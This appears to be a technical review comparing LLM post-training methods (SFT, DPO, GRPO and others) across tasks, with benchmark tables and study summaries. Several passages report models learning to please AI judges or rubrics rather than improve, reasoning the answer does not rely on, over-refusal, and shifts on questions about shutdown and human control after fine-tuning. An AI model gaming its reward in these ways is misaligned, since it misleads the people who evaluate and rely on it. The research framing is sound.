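In 2024, Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, established the widely copied sequence of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the institute's later version and release the data, the code and the model after each stage. The team explains in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that it keeps DPO, despite criticism, because the method takes little compute, is stable and is easy to repeat.

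The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, which answers without a long written chain of reasoning, is the closest match to what the invoicing company needs. It went through these stages:

- **SFT** used about 2.15 million prompts with answers, many of them written by other language models. Training started from a version that had already learned from 2.27 million reasoning examples. In a test on an intermediate model, that head start added 3.3 points to the average score.
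- **DPO** drew on about 260,000 preference pairs. For some, the team took the chosen answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. For others, GPT-4.1 scored several answers and the team used the worst as the rejected one.
- **Reinforcement learning** used about 172,000 prompts: 64,000 in mathematics, 38,000 with precise instructions, 20,000 in programming and 50,000 from general chat. Programs checked the first three groups. An AI judge scored the chat answers, so the rewards in this stage were only partly verifiable.

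Ettinger and colleagues report these scores after each stage.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| AIME 2025 (harder mathematics) | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 |
| HumanEvalPlus (short programs) | 69.8 | 72.9 | 77.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
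| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |

DPO doubled the score on general requests and also greatly improved mathematics. Reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement in programming and in following precise instructions, but factual recall fell below the level it had reached after SFT.

#### What happens without DPO

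Ettinger and colleagues tested whether the last training stage could make up for a missing earlier one, which a table of scores after each stage can't show. They used the 7-billion-parameter Think model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Stages | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT and reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 |
| All three | 74.1 |

Skipping DPO lowered the average score by 2.2 points. Reinforcement learning added slightly less after DPO (1.4 points) than directly after SFT (1.8), so most of DPO's own gain remained after the final stage. The scores come from single evaluation runs, and the smaller differences may be noise. A 10% tolerance is loose for these scores. Ten per cent below 74.1 is 66.7, so a developer using it would accept the model with SFT alone and consider both later stages unnecessary.

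In another experiment, DPO improved a model that further SFT made worse. The researchers took a model that had finished SFT, with an average score of 70.3, and continued SFT on the chosen answers from the preference data. The score fell to 64.5. DPO on the same answers, paired with much worse ones from the small model, instead raised the score to 72.9. The researchers suggest that the chosen answers were weaker than the examples the model had already seen, so copying them did harm, but the contrast with the bad answers was still informative.

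#### Why the proportions differ from the single-task studies

Preference pairs make up only about 11% of the Instruct model's combined SFT and DPO data, almost the reverse of the shares that Raghavendra and colleagues recommend. A general assistant needs examples of many skills, and demonstrations from other models are cheap to generate. More pairs wouldn't necessarily have helped. When Ettinger and colleagues varied the amount of preference data, scores on general requests and logic puzzles stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while mathematics scores kept improving beyond that. They therefore tuned the number of pairs, and the 260,000 figure is the size of the available pool.

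Keeping the highest-scoring model after each training stage can mean discarding the one that would do best after the next. Longer answers tended to win in the preference data, so the team removed chat pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This made the model more concise but lowered its mathematics scores after DPO. After reinforcement learning, however, the concise version was better. The team suggests that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed for each rollout.

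Developers can sometimes skip the first two stages. The team also ran reinforcement learning directly on the pre-trained 7-billion-parameter model, and its mathematics improved sharply within a few hundred updates. But the last part of pre-training had deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning, which gave the model some of the preparation that SFT normally provides.

The main expense of the final stage is GPU time. Software improvements cut one pass over the Think model's reinforcement learning prompts from 14 days on nine machines to seven days on five. The settings also need retuning for each pre-trained model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the institute needed significantly higher learning rates when it moved the Tülu 3 recipe from Llama 3.1 to its own earlier models. A company that copies the order of the stages should therefore keep part of its budget for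 trial runs.

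## Comparing the methods by type of task

When a program can check the answer, reinforcement learning with that check as the reward has usually given the highest accuracy on a single attempt. SFT followed by training on preferences is the best-supported choice for summaries and conversation. There is less evidence on safety, and much of it concerns how training on an unrelated task can make a model less safe.

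### How the yardstick changes the ranking

A test favours methods whose training signal resembles it. If the same AI model scores answers during training and judges the finished policies, any habit it scores highly raises the win rate, whether or not readers would like it. The large gains from rubrics on HealthBench are an example, because one model both rewarded and graded the answers.

Exact-match accuracy has a similar bias. A program compares the model's final answer with a stored one and usually requires it to be in a particular format. A method that trains on exact matches therefore also teaches the model where to put the answer.

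SFT can appear to help or harm a model depending on how answers are scored. Li tested a model with 3 billion parameters on a set of school mathematics problems before and after SFT. When the scoring program accepted answers in any format, the share of problems solved fell from 62.9% to 44.3%. When the program required a specific format, the share rose from 10.7% to 18.0%.

The right rule depends on how the answer is used. A badly formatted total is a failure if the invoicing company's software reads it directly from the model's reply, but the format hardly matters if a customer reads the reply.

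### School mathematics at different model sizes

Li's March 2026 study is the broadest controlled comparison of training rules. Li used the same software for about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Li trained the models on 7,473 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and tested them on another 1,319. Each model gave one answer per problem, and the main results use the strict format.

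Two of the methods are variants of DPO. IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared error, which pushes the gap between the chosen and rejected answers towards a fixed target instead of widening it indefinitely. SimPO drops the reference model and scores an answer $y$ by its average log probability per token:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. SimPO trains the chosen answer's score to exceed the rejected one's by a set margin.

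The table gives accuracy in per cent. The models did not train on the competition problems in MATH.

| Method | GSM8K, 1.5B | MATH, 1.5B | GSM8K, 7B, strict | GSM8K, 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2 | – | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 54.4 | 27.0 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 26.5 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 26.6 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 26.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
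| GRPO | 58.0 | 26.6 | – | – |

At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO did best and SimPO worst. At 7 billion, SimPO had the highest strict score and SFT barely improved on the starting model. Li concludes that developers should test methods at the size they intend to deploy, because results at 3 billion parameters or fewer didn't predict those at 7 billion.

The reversal is smaller under flexible scoring. DPO leads at 7 billion parameters, SimPO falls to fourth, and the gap between the best and worst methods shrinks from 9.4 points to 4.7. Li attributes SimPO's high strict score to good formatting. But formatting alone shouldn't make a strict score higher than a flexible one, because a flexible rule should also extract well-formatted answers correctly. The flexible rule may have extracted other numbers the model wrote after its answer.

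#### How firm the ranking is

The 7-billion-parameter results are less well replicated than they appear. Li discovered that a fault in the training software had given every run the examples in the same order, even runs that were supposed to differ at random. After fixing it, Li repeated the main offline comparisons at 1.5 billion parameters and some at 3 billion. The methods ranked the same, but DPO's score at 1.5 billion fell from 51.2% to 49.1% and SimPO's from 43.4% to 38.7%. Li didn't repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs, where SimPO leads DPO by only two points.

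The choice of test questions also adds uncertainty. For a score near 55% on 1,319 problems, the margin of error is about plus or minus 2.7 points. The margin is smaller when comparing two methods on the same questions, but GRPO's 3.6-point lead over SFT is still modest.

SFT also trained on the dataset's own solutions, while the preference methods trained on pairs of model-generated answers, so the gap between SFT and DPO reflects the examples as well as the training rule. GRPO has no results at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so the study can't show whether it would have beaten SimPO or DPO in the larger models. All the models belong to one family, and the study has a single author.

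LoRA probably didn't cause the reversal, although Li used it for the 7-billion-parameter models and full training for the smaller ones. When Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model both ways, SimPO scored 6.9% each time and SFT's scores differed by only 0.3 points.

#### What happens on other tests

The five methods in the table scored within 0.54 points of one another on MATH, but their scores on GSM8K spanned 19.3 points. The MATH spread is less than one standard error for a test of 5,000 questions, so these scores don't show which method is better on MATH.

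Li takes this as evidence that the choice of method matters mainly on the task the model trained on. The methods might still perform differently if developers used them to train models on competition problems. The trained models also scored within 0.3 points of the starting model on three tests of general knowledge and common sense, so training on school mathematics had little effect there.

#### Versions of the same method

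Li also compared plain DPO with 19 variants, using five runs of each at 1.5 billion parameters. None was significantly better, and SimPO was significantly worse. Comparing 19 variants gives 19 chances of a lucky result, so Li required a p-value below 0.05/19, or 0.0026. The best variant, ORPO, averaged 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%, but its p-value of 0.013 missed that threshold.

A variant that failed this test may still make a difference. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, and a variant that varied as much would have needed a lead of roughly six points to count as significant with only five runs. Li also used each variant's published default settings, and tuning might have helped some of them. The advice to start with plain DPO is reasonable, but Li's estimate that the choice of loss function is worth only about one point is hard to reconcile with SimPO's deficit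 of 11.5 points.

The version of GRPO mattered even more. Li's best version, shown in the table, limits the size of its updates token by token. GSPO, which limits them for whole answers, reached 39.6%, and a third version, CISPO, collapsed to 5.2%. Those two models were scored after one pass through the data rather than three, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a developer who chooses an unsuitable version of GRPO could get a worse result than with any offline method in the table.

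### Problems with one exact answer

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison and colleagues, 2024) separates the effects of data, training procedure and loss function, but covers only two or three methods, as Li notes. The more recent *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* covers SFT, DPO, KTO, PPO and GRPO, using them to train a 14-billion-parameter model to calculate causal effects from probabilities. In one question, traffic congestion affects a second variable, and the model must work out how likely that variable would have been to be high if congestion had been high instead of low. It must answer yes or no and give a number to four decimal places.

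The researchers began with a small round of SFT, then continued with each method separately. The scores are exact-match averages over seven kinds of causal question.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Initial SFT only | 51.0% |
| Further SFT | 70.2% |
| DPO | 52.4% |
| KTO | 57.4% |
| PPO | 92.1% |
| GRPO | 93.5% |

PPO beat DPO by almost 40 points, but the two methods used different information. PPO and GRPO trained the 14-billion-parameter model on its own attempts and rewarded a correct final answer and the right format, which is very close to what the test measures. DPO trained it on pairs of answers written by a much larger model. The chosen answer followed a supplied step-by-step solution, and the rejected one was usually a mistake that the larger model made without help. The smaller model may make different mistakes, which these pairs would not cover.

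PPO also had an exact check here, whereas in ordinary RLHF it relies on a reward model that can be wrong. The result therefore supports training on fresh attempts with a reliable check, but it provides little evidence about whether PPO or DPO makes better use of people's preferences.

The improvement depended partly on the questions' wording. When the researchers rephrased the questions without changing their meaning, the average for PPO and GRPO fell from 92.8% to 85.7%, still far above the starting 51.0%.

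### One attempt or many

All the results so far give the model one attempt at each problem. Pass@k measures something else, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that the problem counts as solved is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time will almost always count as a failure on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts it has a 92% chance of counting as solved.

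Two models can rank in opposite orders depending on whether they get one attempt at each problem or several. Suppose the first model solves half of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the rest, while the second solves every problem 20% of the time. With one attempt, the first scores 45% and the second 20%. With 16 attempts, where one success is enough, the first scores 50% and the second 97%.

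Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *The Invisible Leash?*, which compares SFT with DAPO, a modified version of GRPO. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the same dataset with each method. The tests check only the final answer and are scored in per cent.

| Test (number of problems) | SFT, one attempt | DAPO, one attempt | Before training, 256 attempts | SFT, 256 attempts | DAPO, 256 attempts |
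|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva (272) | 36.0 | 40.8 | 63.2 | 66.9 | 55.2 |
| MATH500 (500) | 78.2 | 85.0 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| AMC 2023 (40) | 60.0 | 62.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 20.0 | 20.0 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 16.7 | 16.7 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 56.7 |

On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, DAPO was better with one attempt and SFT was better with 16 or more. After DAPO, the model solved 12 problems that it hadn't solved in 256 attempts before training, but it no longer solved 34 that it had. After SFT, it solved 28 new problems and no longer solved 18. The AIME tests are too small to show much about which method is better, since one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

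SFT's advantage probably comes partly from its examples, which can include solutions the model would be unlikely to write itself, whereas DAPO can reward only what the model samples. The comparison therefore doesn't imply that SFT on every set of solutions would widen a model's range.

For the invoicing company, the number of attempts that matters depends on the request. It can use tests to choose among many candidate repairs to a customer's program, and sampling 256 short ones costs only about a cent. Pass@256 is therefore a useful measure for repairs if the tests catch bad ones. No program can pick the best of 256 refund replies, so the quality of a single reply matters more for refund requests.

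### Does reinforcement learning add new ability?

Researchers disagree about whether training with verifiable rewards enables a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. The question is clear only if the number of attempts is limited, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability, however tiny, and so could in principle produce any correct solution by chance.

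#### Evidence that it mostly improves reliability

Wu and colleagues compared six models trained by reinforcement learning, ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to the models they had started from. They allowed at least 1,024 attempts per problem and up to 8,192 in mathematics. The trained models could still solve 93% to 99% of the problems that the originals could solve. Problems that the originals couldn't solve made up at most 2% of the trained models' successes, and for every model these were outnumbered by the problems it could no longer solve.

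One of them, ProRL-1.5B-v2, gained 48 solved problems and lost 175. Random sampling alone can move rarely solved problems in or out of the solved set, but it should have produced about as many gains as losses.

The improvement in reliability was often large. On a hard graph-colouring task, in which connected points must have different colours, an earlier ProRL model was right 96% of the time and the original model 12%. With 2,048 attempts per problem, both models solved every problem. On a task of counting animals' legs, the trained model did better with one attempt (28% against 4%), but the original model did better with 1,024 (40% against 30%).

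In one series of tests, scores with many attempts fell further as training went on. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 updates of DAPO. On a set of olympiad problems, its score with 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. A developer who plans to sample many answers should measure pass@k during training, because the last version may not be the best.

The way GRPO trains a model helps explain these results. The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Rewarding successful answers also makes the model produce them more often, so it may stop sampling an unusual method that worked on a few other problems.

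#### Evidence that it can add ability

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can create abilities by making smaller skills reliable enough to combine. Suppose a problem has ten independent steps and a model gets each right 30% of the time. It would solve the whole problem about six times in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If practice on easier problems raised its accuracy on each step to 90%, it would solve the whole problem 35% of the time.

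On this account, none of the individual steps is new, but the model can now do something it could not do before. Wu and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the exceptions in their own data, three puzzle tasks on which the trained model kept its advantage even at the largest number of attempts they tried. They also suggest that training may have taught the model to put answers in the required format more reliably, although they had already adjusted their scoring to accept other formats.

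Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to add ability by giving the model help with problems at the edge of its range. Each round had these steps:

1. The model attempts every problem up to 256 times, and the researchers repeat this with three random seeds. They sort the problems by how many attempts it takes to get a correct answer.
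2. The researchers choose ten problems that took more than 32 attempts and ten that the model failed to solve within 256. A teacher model provides worked solutions, and the researchers use them for a little SFT.
3. They run GRPO on a range of problems, including some the model can already solve, so that there are successes to learn from.

After three rounds, the average score with 256 attempts was 9.8 points higher than before training. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The averages cover five models and three mathematics tests.

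This is good evidence that a training process that includes reinforcement learning can extend a model's range. Reinforcement learning alone may not explain the improvement, because the teacher supplied solutions the model had failed to find. Sorting also requires sampling up to 768 answers per problem in every round.

#### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Pass@k can make the original model appear to have abilities it lacks when the test checks only the final answer. If faulty reasoning reaches the right answer once in 200 attempts, 256 attempts have a 72% chance of including at least one lucky success. Wu and colleagues cite research by Wen and colleagues that also checks the reasoning, and reinforcement learning looks more beneficial by that stricter measure.

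Checking whether reasoning is sound doesn't show whether the model relied on it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests reliance by cutting the written reasoning short at different points and measuring how much the model's predicted answer changes. To test soundness, it gives the reasoning to another model and asks it to work out the answer. The study concludes that rewarding correct answers isn't enough to ensure that the reasoning affects the answer or that someone else can check it. A company that shows customers the reasoning behind a tax calculation would need to test that reasoning as well as the total.

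Both sides of the dispute agree that reinforcement learning with a reliable check makes a model more likely to succeed on its first attempt, so the dispute matters less for choosing a method than it seems. If a model never solves an important kind of problem, its developer should add worked examples or easier versions of the problem before spending money on more rollouts.

### Programming

Results for programming resemble those for mathematics. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, the improvement on LiveCodeBench came from reinforcement learning with tests as part of the reward, not from DPO. The tests in training and evaluation measure the same thing, so this method suits a company that only needs programs to pass good tests.

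With many attempts, the advantage again disappears. Wu and colleagues allowed 2,048 attempts at each problem in one version of LiveCodeBench, both for an earlier ProRL model and for the original model it was trained from. The trained model solved 43.0% of the problems and the original solved 46.4%. AceReason-Nemotron, a 7-billion-parameter model, solved 62.5%, nearly the same as the 62.8% its original solved.

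Training on preferences between passing and failing programs makes use of the company's tests and takes less compute than sampling new repairs throughout training. It still needs to be compared directly with reinforcement learning on the company's own programs, because Li left coding tasks out of the study.

### Instructions, summaries and conversation

A program can check many precise instructions, such as a word limit or a required heading. Reinforcement learning with such checks produced most of Olmo 3's gain on IFEval. This supports using verifiable rewards outside mathematics, but only for the parts of an instruction that a program can check, since a reply can contain exactly 100 words and still not answer the question.

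For summaries, the strongest evidence comes from experiments by Lee and colleagues, in which human evaluators clearly preferred policies trained on either human or AI labels to the SFT model. This is a reason to train on preferences after SFT, and to use AI labels when human labels cost too much.

There is less evidence for choosing between DPO and PPO on such tasks. DPO beat PPO by about four points in a summarisation test judged by GPT-4, but the gap was small and DPO's inventors ran the test. PPO's very large lead on causal questions doesn't contradict this result, because checking a number gives a far more reliable reward than scoring a summary with a learned reward model.

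Most of the evidence on open conversation comes from AI judges. DPO doubled Olmo 3's score on general requests, but GPT-4.1 helped select the preference pairs, so part of this gain may come from learning to produce answers that AI judges rate highly. KTO is the natural choice when the company has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. In one comparison, human judges preferred its answers to DPO's.

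Rubrics suit answers with several requirements but no single correct form, such as medical advice. Because a rubric score can rise while the advice gets worse, experts should still read a sample of the answers.

#### Questions about facts

Reinforcement learning may not help with factual questions, even though a program or judge can check the answers. Wu and colleagues tested a ProRL model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and used GPT-4.1 to check its answers. With 2,048 attempts, the model solved three questions that it couldn't solve before reinforcement learning, but no longer solved 26 that it could. Olmo 3's score on PopQA, another test of factual recall, also fell during reinforcement learning.

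A model can't learn a new fact through reinforcement learning unless it guesses the right answer often enough for the reward to reinforce it. Jiang and colleagues describe systems that instead retrieve relevant documents before answering. Retrieval also lets an employee at the invoicing company update the refund policy without retraining the model.

### Safety and refusal

A developer concerned with safety may want to train a model to refuse harmful requests, or to teach it something else without weakening its existing refusals.

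The clearest comparison for training refusals directly is again the one between human and AI labels, in which AI feedback produced the most harmless answers. The source of the labels made a large difference even though the training method was the same. The models predate 2025, and the results don't show how often the safer ones refused reasonable requests.

#### What training on another task changes

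Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, studied the side effects of teaching a model a narrow skill. They took four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters that had already gone through alignment training, and trained each one on mathematics or programming, using either SFT or GRPO with an automatic check. Then they measured changes in 15 kinds of behaviour, including refusing harmful requests, telling the truth, agreeing too readily with users and following precise instructions.

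SFT moved the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points and GRPO by 1.53, counting improvements and declines alike. The researchers classed a behaviour as unchanged only if a statistical test ruled out a shift of five points or more, the size they considered large enough to matter.

| Result for 60 combinations of model and behaviour | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | 18 | 3 |
| Unchanged | 32 | 47 |
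| Unclear | 10 | 10 |

Individual changes from SFT ranged from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 18. They helped about as often as they harmed, so the main problem is that they are hard to predict. The largest effects were on safety and on questions about power, shutdown and human control. On those questions, the model chooses between two written options, which isn't strong evidence of how it would act.

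GRPO produced three clear changes, all in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model resisted jailbreaks better and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it invented facts more often. Reinforcement learning on mathematics can therefore alter behaviour unrelated to mathematics.

Stopping SFT early may not prevent the damage to instruction following. During training on mathematics, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's IFEval score had already fallen by 7.4 points at the first measurement, and by the end it had fallen by 11.8.

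#### Why SFT changed more

SFT trains the model to copy text it might never have written, while GRPO reweights the model's own answers. GRPO also had a small KL penalty. Elcock and colleagues added one to SFT and remeasured two of the models to test how much a penalty helps.

| Weight of the KL penalty in SFT | Average change |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 points |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points |
| 0.10 | 3.80 points |
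| 0.50 | 2.29 points |

The strongest penalty halved the average change. It pulls the model back towards its old behaviour whether a change was good or bad, and it could limit how much the model learns about the new task.

The training settings may explain some of the remaining difference. On mathematics, SFT made 351 updates with a learning rate (which sets the size of each update) of 0.00002. GRPO made 150 updates at a quarter of that rate. Elcock and colleagues matched the amount of training data, but an SFT run with fewer or smaller updates might have changed the models less. They also trained each combination only once, so a repeated run could give somewhat different results.

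For each of seven concepts, such as refusal, the researchers also compared the models' internal activity on examples with and without the behaviour. SFT often brought the two groups closer together, while GRPO mostly left the distance between them unchanged. For refusal, changes in this distance had a correlation of 0.81 with changes in behaviour across the trained models. A developer could use such measurements as an early warning of changes in behaviour, but would still need to test the models' answers.

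#### Refusing too much

The study's two safety tests contain only harmful requests, some stated plainly and others disguised by jailbreaks. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on both, so the results can't show whether a method causes over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look suspicious.

The company can test for this with pairs of similar requests. For example, the model should tell a customer how to delete a duplicate invoice, but not how to hide invoices from a tax inspector. If training raises the refusal rate for both kinds of request, the model has become more cautious but no better at recognising harm.

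### The best-supported method for each task

The ratings below reflect how many studies support a method, who or what judged the answers, and whether testing used the same signal as training.

| Type of task | Usable signal | Best-supported method | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and other exact answers, one attempt | Check of the final answer | SFT, then GRPO or PPO | Fairly strong by exact match, but mostly for models of up to 14 billion parameters |
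| The same, with many attempts and a reliable checker | Worked solutions | SFT on good solutions | Moderate: one direct comparison, with SFT ahead on five of six tests |
| Programming | Automatic tests | SFT and DPO, then reinforcement learning on the tests | Moderate: one full open pipeline, with few repeated runs |
| Precise instructions | Programmed checks | SFT and DPO, then reinforcement learning on the checks | Moderate, because training and testing use similar checks |
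| Summaries | Human or AI comparisons | SFT, then preference training | Fairly strong with human judges; weak for choosing between DPO and PPO |
| Open conversation | Comparisons, or thumbs-up and thumbs-down | SFT, then DPO for pairs or KTO for single labels | Moderate: mainly AI judges, with some human checks |
| Expert advice with several requirements | Rubric | GRPO with a rubric reward | Limited, because the largest gains come from rubric-based tests |
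| Factual recall | Stored answers or source documents | Retrieving documents; reinforcement learning can reduce recall | Moderate for the loss of recall; no direct comparison with retrieval |
| Refusing harmful requests | AI comparisons under written instructions | SFT, then reinforcement learning on AI feedback | Moderate for harmlessness with human judges; weak for over-refusal |
| Learning a narrow skill without changing other behaviour | Automatic check | GRPO, or SFT with a KL penalty if no check exists | Moderate: four models, with one run for each combination |

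## Finding out whether the training signal rewarded the wrong thing

A rising score during training shows only that the model has become better at earning that score. To learn whether the model's answers have improved, a developer needs a second measurement that the training signal didn't influence. The right measurement depends on the signal, because demonstrations, comparisons, clicks, AI judges and automatic tests go wrong in different ways.

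### Demonstrations that contain facts the model lacks

Suppose an employee writes an example reply saying that a certain bank takes nine days to process refunds. If the model learned nothing about that bank in pre-training, SFT trains it to give a precise answer without any basis. Several researchers suspected that such training teaches a model to answer confidently whether or not it knows the facts.

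Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning a model on new facts makes it hallucinate more (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*). They asked a PaLM 2 model short factual questions many times, with different prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

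When half the training facts were unknown to the model, accuracy was 43.0% if training stopped at the best point on a separate development set, and 38.8% after 50 passes, when the model had memorised all its training examples. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so most of the loss in accuracy came late in training. When every training fact was unknown, accuracy on questions the model had reliably answered before this training fell from 95.6% to 55.8% between the same two points.

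Stopping early therefore avoids most of the harm. Removing the unknown facts also works, and it left the best score almost unchanged. As a third remedy, the researchers kept the questions but replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know". The model then got 61.8% of the questions it answered right, which gives these shares of all test questions:

| Training answer for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
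|---|---|---|---|
| The fact, stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| The fact, 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know", stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know", 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The new labels cut wrong answers by more than half but also eliminated some right ones. This is a good trade-off for refund questions, where a wrong answer does more harm than a referral to an employee.

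Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, looked for a way to teach a model new facts without losing old ones. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other facts it had known rose to 93% and then fell to 78%. To reduce this loss, they used self-distillation. They trained the model for one pass on known facts, froze a copy, and then trained the model on all the facts with a penalty for moving away from the copy's token probabilities. Accuracy on the old facts fell by only about two points, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as with ordinary fine-tuning.

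Self-distillation also helped on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset. Accuracy on known facts ended 1.7 points below its peak, compared with 7.4 points below with ordinary SFT, and the win rate on general requests was slightly higher.

Kaplan and colleagues doubt that a habit of confident answering is the main cause. They taught the model up to a million invented places, some with city-like names such as "Bergadena" and others with random identifiers. If the habit were the main cause, the type of name shouldn't matter. But at a million facts, the city-like names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the identifiers lowered it by at most four. This suggests that new facts interfere with similar old ones. A change in habit may still contribute, because Gekhman and colleagues had found damage even on kinds of question absent from training.

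The company can detect the problem by choosing a few hundred questions that the model answers correctly before SFT and asking them again after each pass. Mixing old facts into the new data may not be enough to keep the model from forgetting them, since *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that this helped only partly.

### Preference pairs that reward length

Annotators and AI judges often favour the longer of two answers, and a model trained with DPO can learn to treat length as quality. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) examined this in Tülu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It used AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4 answers averaging 363 words, and a version of the test that picks reference answers of similar length to the model's. DPO made the models' answers longer and raised their win rates on both versions,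 but by more on AlpacaEval. The models had improved, but by less than their AlpacaEval win rates implied.

One remedy changes the loss. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a length penalty. If the developer subtracts α points of reward for every token, the derivation of DPO gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\Delta_\theta + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

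where $\Delta_\theta$ is the gap in implied reward between the chosen and rejected answers, and $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens. Suppose α is 0.01 and the chosen reply is 100 tokens longer. Length alone then predicts that choice with a probability of 73%, so at the start of training the pair gets a weight of 0.27 instead of DPO's 0.5. If the chosen reply is 100 tokens shorter, its weight is 0.73, because annotators preferred it despite its length.

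At the same average answer length, models trained this way had win rates, as judged by GPT-4, close to 20% higher than ordinary DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data and close to 15% higher on Reddit summaries. But they were trained with a much lower β, so some of the gain may have come from a weaker pull towards the reference model. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a similar pattern for another modified loss, with answers 10–40% shorter and better test results.

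### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Because DPO needs only a wider gap between the probabilities of the two answers, training can lower both. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability, and show that the lost probability can go to an answer with the opposite meaning. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

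This happens partly because "No" and "Never" are similar. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and DPO moves the model in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's. The subtraction removes most of what the two words share, so the remaining direction may have little to do with refusing and can favour an unrelated word.

The same thing happened when the researchers tried to make two models refuse harmful requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a refusal counted as better than a harmful answer. But for over 70% of requests both answers were refusals, so most pairs consisted of two similar texts. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%. Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The models also refused fewer of the requests they hadn't trained on.

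Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score to find the pairs responsible. If $H^+$ is the sum of the model's internal representations over the tokens of the preferred answer, and $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected one, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

A higher score means more similar answers. On a general preference dataset, the preferred answers' probability fell more in groups of pairs with higher scores, while the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other was not a useful predictor. Training with DPO on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term for the preferred answer also prevented the fall in probability, but it raised refusals less than filtering did. Keeping more than about 15% of the pairs brought the problem back, so filtering discards most of the data,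 which is expensive if people labelled it.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces displacement to the KL penalty. DPO's loss also fits a problem in which the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. Let $t$ be an answer's new probability divided by its reference probability. The penalty contains the term $t \log t$, which is lowest when $t$ is $1/e$, or about 0.37. If an answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, the best policy for this problem cuts the probability of every answer in the dataset to about 37% of its reference value or less. The researchers replaced the term with $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest when $t$ is 1. They report less displacement than with DPO and competitive results.

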